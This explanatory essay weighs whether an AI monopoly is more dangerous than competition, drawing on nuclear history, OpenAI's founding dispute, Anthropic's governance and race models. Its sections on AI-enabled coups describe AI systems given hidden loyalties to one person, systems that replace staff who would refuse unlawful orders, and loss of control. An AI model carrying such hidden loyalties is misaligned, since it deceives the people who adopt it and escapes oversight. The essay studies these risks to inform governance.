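# Whether a monopoly on powerful AI is more dangerous than competition, and what nuclear monopolies suggest

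## What the choice between monopoly and competition means

Researchers who study the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how many organisations should control the most capable systems. Some fear a monopoly, because nobody outside it would be strong enough to stop it from abusing its position. Others fear competition, because each organisation would have a reason to rush and skimp on safety to avoid falling behind. Both fears assume that AI will become powerful enough to decide who governs. Nuclear weapons are the usual comparison, because the United States alone had them from 1945 to 1949 and rival states have had them since.

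### Powerful AI, monopoly and decisive advantage

Powerful AI, or transformative AI, is AI that changes society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at most mental work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, illustrated the stakes by asking readers to imagine a "country of geniuses", some 50 million strong, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. The question of monopoly is who would control that country, and whether anyone else would control another like it.

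An AI monopoly exists when one company, state or joint project holds the most capable AI and no rival is close enough in capability to check it. This differs from the antitrust sense, because a firm could sell 90% of the world's AI services without having such a monopoly if a competitor's best system were only a month behind.

A decisive strategic advantage is stronger than a monopoly, because it is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else if it chooses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Katja Grace summarised his reasoning in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading guide to the book. Leading technical projects have tended to be a few months to a few years ahead of the next. How much such a lead matters depends on the speed of progress. As a simplification, suppose that capability is a single number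 and that two projects follow the same path three months apart. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 19% more capable. If it doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a contribution to the same guide, doubted that a small group could get that far. He argued that new technologies usually spread because an inventor gains more by selling them widely than by hoarding them, and because the rest of the world does more research than any one team. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. Another reader objected that a project would only have to overpower the world's armies, not outproduce its whole economy.

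Budgets have also grown since 2014. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal puts private investment in AI in the United States at more than $109 billion in 2024. A developer with $100 billion to spend would reach Christiano's threshold with a hundredfold gain. Christiano's point about diffusion still holds with larger budgets, though. Grace added a related point, that AI could outproduce humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage if different parties controlled different copies of it.

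### Three levels of monopoly

Monopoly can mean one company within a country, one country in the world, or one project for the whole world. Much confusion comes from arguing for one of these and claiming the benefits of another.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, examines merging all Western developers into a single project. The merger would remove most of the racing between Western companies, although teams inside the project might still compete. Its effect on the race with China is much less clear. Pooling every Western chip could speed up American work and lengthen the American lead, which would make it easier to pause later. But China might pool its own chips in response, and the merged project might be slower because it had more bureaucracy and fewer independent ideas. China might also try harder to steal the project's models,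 or to slow it down by other means, such as blockading Taiwan. And if the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, slowing down at the critical moment could become politically harder. Forethought leaves the net effect open, but its best guess is that racing between the two countries would intensify.

The reverse is just as possible. One country could hold every leading AI system while half a dozen of its companies raced one another without foreign rivals.

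A government can merge the AI companies on its own territory but not those abroad, so the easiest monopoly to create would leave the international race running. Only a worldwide project could end the race both between companies and between countries, and only if every capable state joined and none cheated. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers such a collaboration between governments.

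### Four dangers

The first danger is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests and people cannot correct them. The second is abuse by whoever controls the AI, from rigged elections to permanent dictatorship. The third is war between states. The fourth is the spread of dangerous capabilities, such as help with making biological weapons, to people who would use them. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, similarly distinguishes between AI that develops its own goals, misuse by small actors and misuse by large ones.

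Writers on the subject generally expect monopoly and competition to affect the four dangers as follows.

| Danger | Monopoly | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | The holder can afford to go slowly, but no outside system can contain its mistakes | Rivals hurry and test less, though they may expose one another's failures |
| Abuse by whoever is in charge | Nobody outside is strong enough to resist | Rivals can resist, and have a motive to reveal misconduct |
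| War between states | A secure lead may keep the peace; an insecure one may invite attack | Equals may deter each other, or stumble into a crisis |
| Spread of dangerous capabilities | Fewer systems to guard, but a richer prize for thieves | More copies, more places to steal from and more reason to release |

Several of these expectations rest on race dynamics, meaning the pressure on rivals to move faster and spend less on safety than they would if they could all agree. But competition can also encourage safety. Forethought notes that companies may publish safety research to look responsible, or build safer products where customers want them and can tell the difference. A binding speed limit or safety standard for every developer could also relieve the pressure without merging developers. The real alternative to a monopoly may therefore be regulated competition, which would make the case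 for a monopoly weaker than if the alternative were unregulated competition.

Monopoly and competition share some dangers. Racing can make abuse more likely as well as accidents, because a developer in a hurry has less time to guard against either a coup or faulty AI. Power concentration, the gathering of political, economic or military power in few hands, can happen with three companies almost as easily as with one. Choosing between monopoly and competition also means weighing different kinds of risk against each other. Forethought asks whether to prefer a world in which the United States is more likely to stay ahead of China but also more likely to become a dictatorship. It calls the overall effect of centralising very unclear, but leans against it because of the concentration of power.

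### From the singleton to the "AGI dictatorship"

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that enforced itself everywhere. An AI monopoly could lead to a singleton but is not the same thing, because a company might have the best AI in the world and still be subject to the courts.

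Bostrom thought the main advantage of a singleton was coordination. It could end arms races, which are costly even when no war follows. But if a singleton goes bad, he noted, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. When one state among many goes wrong, others may overtake it or intervene, its people may emigrate, and foreign examples may inspire reform. None of these corrections would be available under a singleton, and with good enough surveillance it might last for ever. He thought a singleton was more likely than not to form eventually. Much of the later writing on AI assumed a single winner, an assumption that *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) criticises.

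OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was founded partly to avoid a single winner in AI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces a May 2015 email in which Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. A month later Altman called a distributed future the safest, but in the same message he proposed that five people decide how to use the technology wherever the answer was not obvious.

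Musk particularly feared DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which he said had a philosophy of "one mind to rule the world". Greg Brockman, another founder, made the basic case for competition in March 2016, arguing that many agents of about equal capability could keep any one bad actor in check. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, had already recognized that if progress came suddenly, publishing everything could help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build unsafe AI. He therefore expected OpenAI to share less of its science as it got closer to building AI. The founders had run into the conflict between abuse and the spread of capabilities within weeks of announcing the company.

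In 2017 OpenAI's founders concluded that AGI would cost billions of dollars, and they began negotiating the terms of a for-profit company. Musk proposed that he appoint four directors and the others appoint three. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to twelve or sixteen members. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman answered in an email that OpenAI (2024) later published. They wrote that OpenAI's aim was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one, so they thought it made no sense to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk had said that their freedom to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed because they thought that once the company was truly on track to AGI, it would matter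 more than any individual in it. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and how AGI connected to his political goals. Musk broke off the talks nine minutes after the email.

Musk eventually sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose, and the dispute over control went before a jury in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*, reported Musk's testimony that his majority would have shrunk as new shareholders came in, as his stake in Tesla had, and OpenAI's reply that he had given no assurance of this. Altman, however, told the court that Musk had first asked for 90% of the equity and had always wanted a majority, according to Hairsine (2026) in *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies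 About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports Altman's claim that Musk promised to hold control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so. Asked what would happen to his control when he died, Musk had supposedly suggested passing it to his children. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, recorded Altman's testimony that OpenAI's founders did not think any one person should control AGI, however good that person's intentions.

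The jury found on 18 May that Musk had sued too late, and it never ruled on the merits (Fortune, 2026). PBS reported that Musk promised to appeal. The emails are better evidence than the testimony because their writers were not yet defending a lawsuit, although OpenAI chose which ones to publish. They show that people close to the work took the possibility of a private AI dictatorship seriously in 2017, and that being on good terms with Musk did not reassure them. It is impossible to know whether Musk would have given up control.

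Musk had wanted a counterweight to Google. He then launched his own company, xAI, in 2023, and seven former leaders of OpenAI formed Anthropic. Whatever each founder's motive, an effort that began in fear of one company's dominance ended with several companies in a race. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, called that "winner take all" struggle itself a threat to humanity, according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). He expected the first company to reach AGI to keep extending its lead.

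### Who holds the most capable AI in late 2026

In December 2026, nobody has an AI monopoly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest public models. Chinese developers are some months behind, and they offer the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so outsiders cannot measure exactly how far apart the companies are.

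Computing power is less evenly spread. According to Segal, the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters as of May 2025, and China had 15%. Those figures are more than a year old, but they suggest that the United States is much closer to a monopoly than any single American company is. This does not mean that the American government controls the technology. It spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, a small fraction of what private investors put in, and Segal treats the leading companies as geopolitical powers themselves. A future monopolist could be a state, a firm, or a firm that a state has taken over, and each would face different restraints.

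### What different kinds of evidence can test

Researchers can use arguments about institutions to identify what might restrain a single controller and how it might escape those restraints, but not to estimate how likely it is to escape. Economic models can show whether an extra competitor makes developers more careless under certain assumptions about the prize and the cost of safety, but those assumptions may not fit AI. Behavioural experiments can test whether people act as the models predict, though only with stakes far smaller than control of the world.

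The nuclear record shows how states behaved when the stakes were real. In a nuclear monopoly, one side of a dispute has nuclear weapons and the other has none. The only worldwide case is the American monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Historians can ask whether the holder of a monopoly started a preventive war, which is a war begun now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. They can also ask whether it succeeded at compellence, the use of threats to make an opponent change what it is doing, as opposed to deterrence, which discourages the opponent from acting. But bombs have no goals of their own, so the record is far more informative about war and abuse than about loss of control. The conduct of AI companies and governments is evidence about the right technology and often about the people who would hold the power, but all of it comes from years in which every one of them had rivals.

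## Why a single controller might abuse its power, and what could restrain it

AI developers today have competitors who watch them, customers who can go elsewhere and employees who can quit. A monopolist would have fewer of these constraints, and with good enough AI it might have almost none. The argument that a monopolist would abuse its power is based on this loss of constraints, so it applies to ordinary people as well as unusually bad ones.

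### What rivals and employees prevent

Competitors are good at catching one another's misconduct. Few people outside the leading companies have the skill to tell whether a developer tested a system honestly or trained it to favour its owner. Rival developers have that skill, and they gain customers when a competitor is disgraced. Forethought counts the loss of these expert critics among the main drawbacks of merging Western developers. Journalists, courts and academics would still watch a merged project, but they could not build the systems they were judging and perhaps could not use them.

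Competition also pushes companies to sell good systems, because a company that keeps its best model to itself loses business to one that doesn't. The public therefore gets something fairly close to the best. A monopolist could keep its best system private indefinitely and sell a weaker one at a high price, leaving anyone who wanted to investigate or resist the monopolist with worse tools.

A single project would probably also grow closer to its government. As Forethought points out, there is only one president, and he has limited time for each company. One project could get much more of his attention, as well as state resources that no single company has now. The officials supposed to supervise the project would in turn come to depend on it.

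These are differences of degree, but replacing people with AI would be a more radical change. Even a dictator needs soldiers who will shoot, officials who will process his orders and technicians who will keep the electricity running, and rulers have fallen when such people refused. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that automating important state functions could reduce the human support needed to seize power. They write that existing checks work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else.

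How soon anyone could do that depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. According to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development in March 2026 with people supervising only in broad terms, and 26% by August. They consider what would happen if this share reached 100%. The result depends on *r*, which measures the returns to research effort. Better AI adds research labour, but each further advance is harder to find. If *r* is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the added labour and progress fades. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and above 1 it accelerates for as long as *r* stays there. Chan and colleagues cite historical estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half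 of full automation.

If AI progress were ten times faster than today, a rival still four months behind the leader would be missing advances that would take forty months at today's pace. Progress might not speed up that much, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold it back. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on that point mixed. Rivals might also copy the leader faster than they do now. But a check that depends on rivals catching up within a few months could stop working quite suddenly.

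### Three routes to a seizure of power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe three ways a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country. First, leaders could replace their human staff with AI that is loyal to them personally. A soldier may refuse an unlawful order and an official may leak it, but AI trained to obey one person would do neither. Second, somebody could build hidden loyalties into systems that other people then adopt, believing them to be neutral. Third, a few people could gain power through exclusive access to AI that surpasses human experts at strategy, persuasion or cyber offence. According to Forethought's summary of the same research, also called *AI-enabled coups*, the most likely plotters are the heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and even established democracies are at risk.

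A monopoly would help with some of these more than others. Exclusive access is almost a monopoly by definition. Hidden loyalties are probably easier to plant in a single project, because fewer independent experts could find them. But a head of state could build a personally loyal AI workforce even in a competitive market, by buying from any company willing to supply one. Competition would do little to prevent this unless every capable supplier refused or the law blocked the sale.

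Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for hidden loyalties and share their best systems with several outside parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical functions from several independent suppliers. A well-run monopoly could adopt all of these measures except buying from several suppliers.

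Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes an extreme case of exclusive access. Somebody has to decide what principles the first AGI will follow and who may change them, and the obvious candidate is the governing board of the project that built it. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the project might be able to automate almost the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other states without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a competing system. The board would then be a world government, even though nobody had decided to create one. It could give the power back only by choice, for instance by publishing the model.

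Forethought calls this speculative, and thinks a private company is the least likely to get that far, because the company's own government starts with much more physical force and can take it over. A government's project has no such superior, but foreign states could still threaten it with war or withhold the equipment it needs to make chips. A coalition of governments would have fewer outsiders to worry about, and if it included all the chipmaking countries, nobody outside could cut off its supply.

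Some critics compare a single project to the One Ring in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupted even people who wanted to use it for good. The comparison raises two objections. The first is that people who live at the controller's mercy lose an important kind of freedom even if the controller treats them well, just as a slave with a kind master is still a slave. The second is that a controller who needs nobody has less reason to behave decently. Most people behave decently in part because they live among others of roughly equal power, whose help they need and whose anger they want to avoid. A project with enormous power would also attract people who want power, so it might not stay in the hands of the idealists who founded it.

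American restraint during the nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 suggests that a democracy with a large military lead will not necessarily use it to rule everyone. But the American government still needed soldiers, taxpayers and voters, and a controller with good enough AI would need them much less.

### Theft, and the verdict against one Western project

Forethought could not tell whether merging the Western developers would speed up or slow down the race with China, or whether it would make theft of a model's weights more or less likely. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI system, so anyone who copies them has the system. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them and the government's best protection. But it would also be a more valuable target and attract more serious attacks, possibly before its defences were ready.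 Some security risks also grow with the number of people and buildings, so a project larger than all the separate companies combined could be harder to protect than they were.

A merger would make powerful AI harder to steal, but also a more attractive target. The extra difficulty would keep out small groups, which lack the resources to overcome it, but China has the resources and would have a stronger motive than before. Forethought therefore thinks a merger is more likely to keep powerful AI from terrorists than from China. It also sees no reason in principle why the government could not protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves, and either would provide much of the benefit without a merger.

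Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. To limit this, the project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, publish its risk assessments and accept a ban on political lobbying. But it would do these things only because rules required it, whereas a company in a competitive market shares its products because it would otherwise lose business. Forethought had not seen a plan that came close to explaining what would stop a centralised project from ignoring the rules once it had huge amounts of power.

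This is the main reason Forethought tentatively opposes centralising, but its position depends on some judgements that other people reject. It thinks regulation could feasibly limit the harm from racing between Western companies, and it puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who expected regulation to fail and thought such a catastrophe more likely than not could accept the rest of the analysis and still favour centralising.

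Forethought also argues that a monopoly isn't inevitable. Rising training costs will reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two developers could split the revenue equally and both cover their costs. A government could also stop the leader from getting too far ahead. It might require the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best, or to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power. Whether selling weights would be enough depends on how much advantage a developer gets from ten times as much computing power, which could change as AI improves.

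### Whether secure power would improve a ruler

*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026) argues, by contrast, that power has corrupted rulers because they had to fight for it and could always lose it (ASI is artificial superintelligence). A king who expected his rivals to torture his family had a strong reason to strike first. His advisers had reasons to flatter him, so he made terrible mistakes. He also needed his subjects' labour, which gave him a reason to exploit them.

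A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would be safe. He could get the truth by asking, and he could make everyone rich at almost no cost to himself. Since most people care at least a little about others, the author expects him to become a better person over decades or centuries. The author puts the chance of a good outcome at 90–99%. The remaining 1–10% is the chance that a truly horrible person takes control and never improves.

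The essay's historical examples are mostly about greed and ignorance. A Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production, and slaughtered so many animals that few were left for later years. King Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congo for the rubber trade. The author thinks that famines from bad management have killed at least ten times as many people under dictatorships as malice has. These cases suggest that a richer and better-informed tyrant would have fewer reasons to hurt people. They cannot show how a perfectly secure one would behave because, as the author says, there has never been one. The essay's longest example, Russian serfdom, is its weakest, since everything the author knows about it came from asking two AI models.

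One reader replied that a willingness to hurt people for profit or pleasure is what makes someone dangerous. The author answered that most powerful people have more empathy than sadism, and that profit would mean nothing to someone who could already outproduce the rest of the world. This answer works for labour and land, but it is less convincing for things that only other people can provide, such as obedience, admiration, sex or revenge. A superintelligence could make food almost free, but people forced to submit would still be harmed. The author lists forced adulation as a risk but guesses that most rulers would find it unsatisfying.

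Until every possible rival has lost the means to resist, the ruler is still in the kind of contest that the author blames for cruelty, and the winner may simply be whoever fought hardest. The author admits that competition favours bad people and makes them worse, and expects that the transition could be rough. But the transition is when the new ruler has the most reason to kill or imprison his opponents, and centuries of later self-improvement would not bring back the dead. He could also ignore honest advice and tell his AI to flatter him, though the author thinks he would find it hard to forget that he had asked for flattery. Laboratory experiments on power cannot settle these questions, because they cannot make a volunteer as powerful or as safe from rivals as such a ruler would be.

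The author would rather have a small group in charge than one person, and arithmetic supports this. Suppose that anyone likely to gain control has a one-in-20 chance of being a terrible ruler. If seven such people decided everything by majority vote, and their characters were independent, the chance that four or more were terrible would be only about one in 5,000. The real improvement would be smaller, because people who share power have usually chosen each other, and one of them may push the others out. The reduced risk is still a good reason to divide control, even inside a monopoly.

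### Cheap weapons and the number of controllers

A better argument for restricting powerful AI is that it might design weapons that are cheap to make and very hard to defend against. A gun gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, but the power of someone whose AI can invent weapons or build better AI could keep growing. Defence may keep up in some areas, as encryption has mostly protected ordinary people's messages. But defenders have to prepare for every kind of attack, while an attacker needs only one that works. If access were wide, somebody would also have to watch everyone who had the technology. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* warns that surveillance on this scale would create the concentrated power that wide access was supposed to prevent.

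If each holder of dangerous AI had a 0.1% chance of using it catastrophically in any year, independently of the others, the annual risk of catastrophe would be 0.1% with one holder, about 0.2% with two, and about 63% with a thousand. This is a very strong argument against giving dangerous AI to everybody, but a weak one for preferring one controller to two. The United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons and still cooperated to stop others from getting them. The United States and China could likewise cooperate to stop the spread of the most dangerous kinds of AI while remaining rivals.

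This calculation is weak because rivals do not act independently. A government that fears a surprise attack may be much more likely to strike than one with nobody to fear, so two holders might be far more than twice as dangerous as one. The essay's author expects this fear to make roughly equal rivals unstable, because AI would keep inventing new weapons and the first to use them might win. Even so, the author finds it fairly plausible that the United States and China could advance side by side, with nuclear weapons deterring each from sabotaging the other. The threat of cheap weapons would justify a monopoly only if rivalry added more danger than it removed.

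Some defenders of concentration add that AI could make a comfortable life so cheap that everyone could have one if even a few of the controllers cared about other people. This eases the worry about poverty but doesn't answer the objection about freedom, because everyone would depend on support that the controllers could withdraw.

### Dividing control inside one project

If a single project existed, its designers could spread control among many people. Nuclear forces already work like this to some extent. In principle a government could use its bombs to blackmail its own citizens, but a long chain of people would have to cooperate, and some of them would probably refuse. An AI project could similarly require officials from several institutions to approve each large training run and each change to the model's instructions.

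But AI could replace the people in the chain. An official whose only power is to refuse an order loses that power once a machine can carry out the order instead. To restrain the leader, the people in the chain would have to control something the leader could not get any other way, such as cryptographic keys or physical access to the computers. They would need that control before the project's AI could help the leader get around them.

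Another option is to have the AI itself refuse some orders. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require their AI systems to follow the law, and could publish key information about how those systems are supposed to behave. They also suggest giving citizens access to AI that could help them detect and contest abuse. A law-following system might refuse an illegal order, as a conscientious official would. But the controller could retrain it, so outsiders would need a way to check which version was running.

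Forethought has suggested limiting what the project may do. Developers first train a base model on an enormous amount of data (pre-training), which is very expensive, and then adapt it to particular uses (fine-tuning). A central project could have a monopoly on pre-training and safety testing, but would have to share its models with several private companies that would fine-tune them and compete for customers. Western companies would no longer race to build bigger base models, but customers could still choose between suppliers. The project would have no sales revenue to spend on political influence.

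The project would still have every new model first, and it would need AI for its own research and testing, so its staff would have exclusive access to the most capable systems for at least a while. Companies that relied on the project for their only important input might also be afraid to criticise it. Holding their own copies of the weights would help, because a company that could only reach the model over the internet would be out of business as soon as the project cut it off, but more copies would also mean more places from which the weights could be stolen. Even companies with their own copies would fall behind once the project stopped sharing new models, so they could resist a takeover only if they acted early.

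### An international project

In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes dividing control among governments. His model is Intelsat, an organisation that governments created to run communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply. They would ban all other frontier training runs on their territory and hire one or more companies to build AGI for them.

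The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what principles it must follow, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to win over at least five of the other eight founders.

A gap in this arrangement could give the United States more than two thirds of the votes. The other founders would together hold 15% of the shares, countries in good standing would hold 10%, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Those later members could include companies, whose shares would carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, and only voting shares counted towards the total, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. MacAskill's draft treaty also leaves out the requirement for the founders' agreement, so under that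 text the United States could then make every major decision by itself, including amending the treaty. Fixing its share of the votes at 52% and restoring the requirement for the founders' agreement would solve the problem on paper.

MacAskill also proposes physical restraints. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The founders would encrypt the weights and split them among themselves. They could, for example, divide the key into nine parts so that any six would unlock the model but five would reveal nothing.

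Physical restraints are harder to ignore than votes, but they have limits. Splitting a model's weights protects a stored copy better than a running one, because a computer needs usable weights to run the model. The American government could also send soldiers to the data centres on its own territory and disconnect the kill switches. MacAskill thinks it might not accept kill switches in the first place. He suggests instead that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy its own, but then the other founders could not destroy the American chips.

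The allies' best threat might be to stop supplying chips and chipmaking machines. That would hurt a country still building its data centres, but installed chips would keep working for years. If AI progress sped up as much as Chan and colleagues think possible, the shortage might arrive too late to matter. The allies would have the most influence before the project succeeded, so they could insist on the best terms then. MacAskill wants the first agreement to last no more than five years after AGI, or until 2045 if that comes sooner, so that its members do not settle the world's permanent constitution in a hurry. But a project that had become a world government by then might not want to renegotiate.

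Forethought gives several reasons for preferring a coalition of democracies to a project that includes everyone. Moving from one ruler to a coalition of a hundred million people multiplies the number of people with a say by a hundred million, while expanding from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with only 31% in the likely member countries. These are reasonable arguments for avoiding a dictatorship, but they will not satisfy the billions of people outside the coalition, who would have to trust its promise to respect their countries' sovereignty. Outsiders would also lose one of their few threats against the coalition if it contained every important chipmaker.

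MacAskill supports the project only tentatively. He worries that it might be bureaucratic and might concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. He has become more hesitant since he first wrote the proposal, because he now thinks it more likely that AI research will accelerate only modestly and that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI safe.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

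Companies have also tried to restrain themselves. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has trustees with no financial stake in the company and the power to choose some of its directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, called it "a kind of modest experiment". It also explained that a supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement, and that the required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 critique, complained that Anthropic had not published the details and had never shown that the trust could do anything the stockholders disliked. In June 2026, Fortune reported on a paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust.

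More details came out in October 2026, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the filing creates five classes of stock, only one of which is for sale. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explain what each class does.

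| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | 49.9% of the general vote |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote, with a single share |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of most directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few special matters |
| N | Strategic partners | No general vote |

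Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can decide. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* contrasts this with SpaceX, where Elon Musk holds concentrated power. Dario Amodei cannot outvote his colleagues, although one of them is his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. According to Lichtenberg, the founders keep their 50.1% even if Anthropic issues more stock, and lose it only when fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that directors would then serve staggered three-year terms. A hostile buyer could therefore replace only about a third of the board at a time.

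Anthropic's structure protects it quite well from impatient investors, but it is less clear what protects the public from Anthropic. The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, but it can replace most of the directors, and they could dismiss him. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for ordinary good governance, not AI safety. If he is right, the trust could restrain founders who had lost their employees' support, but popular founders could remove that restraint.

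OpenAI showed how much popularity can matter. Its board, which had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman and no duty to make money for shareholders, fired him in November 2023. Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's employees, many of whom held valuable equity, demanded his return. He was back within five days, and two of the directors who had fired him resigned, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and customers that the same thing could not happen there. The new share structure makes it harder for investors to force a reversal. But employees were a large part of the pressure at OpenAI, and at Anthropic they have a formal role in overruling the trust.

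The same employees might one day turn against a chief executive who abused his position. Either way, their influence comes from the company's need for them, which will shrink as AI takes over more of their work. The trust would then have to rely almost entirely on the law. KSL reported that Anthropic's directors would have to follow the company's public-benefit provisions even if someone who did not share its mission acquired the trust's stock. A court could enforce that duty as long as the company still obeyed court orders.

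Forethought doubts that corporate governance could control a company this powerful, because it was not designed to restrain political power and has never been tested in that role. A chief executive with AGI might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. While the government still had the stronger force, it could respond by seizing the company. It would then have the company's AI as well as its own police and army, and its leaders would need restraints at least as strong as the ones the company had ignored.

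## What economic models say about the number of competitors

The main reason to accept a single controller, even though it would be so hard to restrain, is that several rivals might race each other into a catastrophe. Researchers have modeled such races mathematically since at least 2013. In most of these models, adding a competitor makes a catastrophe more likely, but some also include ways to slow the race without removing competitors.

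### Safety as a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum *µ*, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

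A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, because the AI works with probability *s* whichever team wins. But the cut also makes the team's own AI riskier, which matters only if the team wins, and its chance of winning is 1/*n*. The expected gain equals the expected loss when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. If *µ* and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

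The race gets safer if skill matters more (a higher *µ*) or if the teams dislike each other less (a lower *e*). It gets more dangerous if the teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a leader who can see a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay in front. For two teams with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give no risk when no team knows any capability, even its own, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when both teams know both.

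Even in this model, adding teams does not always raise the risk. When each team knows only its own capability and *e* is 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% if *µ* is 1, but lowers it from 3% to 1.3% if *µ* is 5. When *µ* is 5, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against four others. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge in most but not all situations.

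In the earlier models, teams choose a level of safety once and can't respond to one another. They also have no budgets, so a team can't buy both more speed and more safety. Later models change both assumptions, which changes the results.

### Why firms might race towards a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which slows the firm down but makes AGI less likely to end in doom. In the model, if the industry's total resources are fixed, splitting them among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

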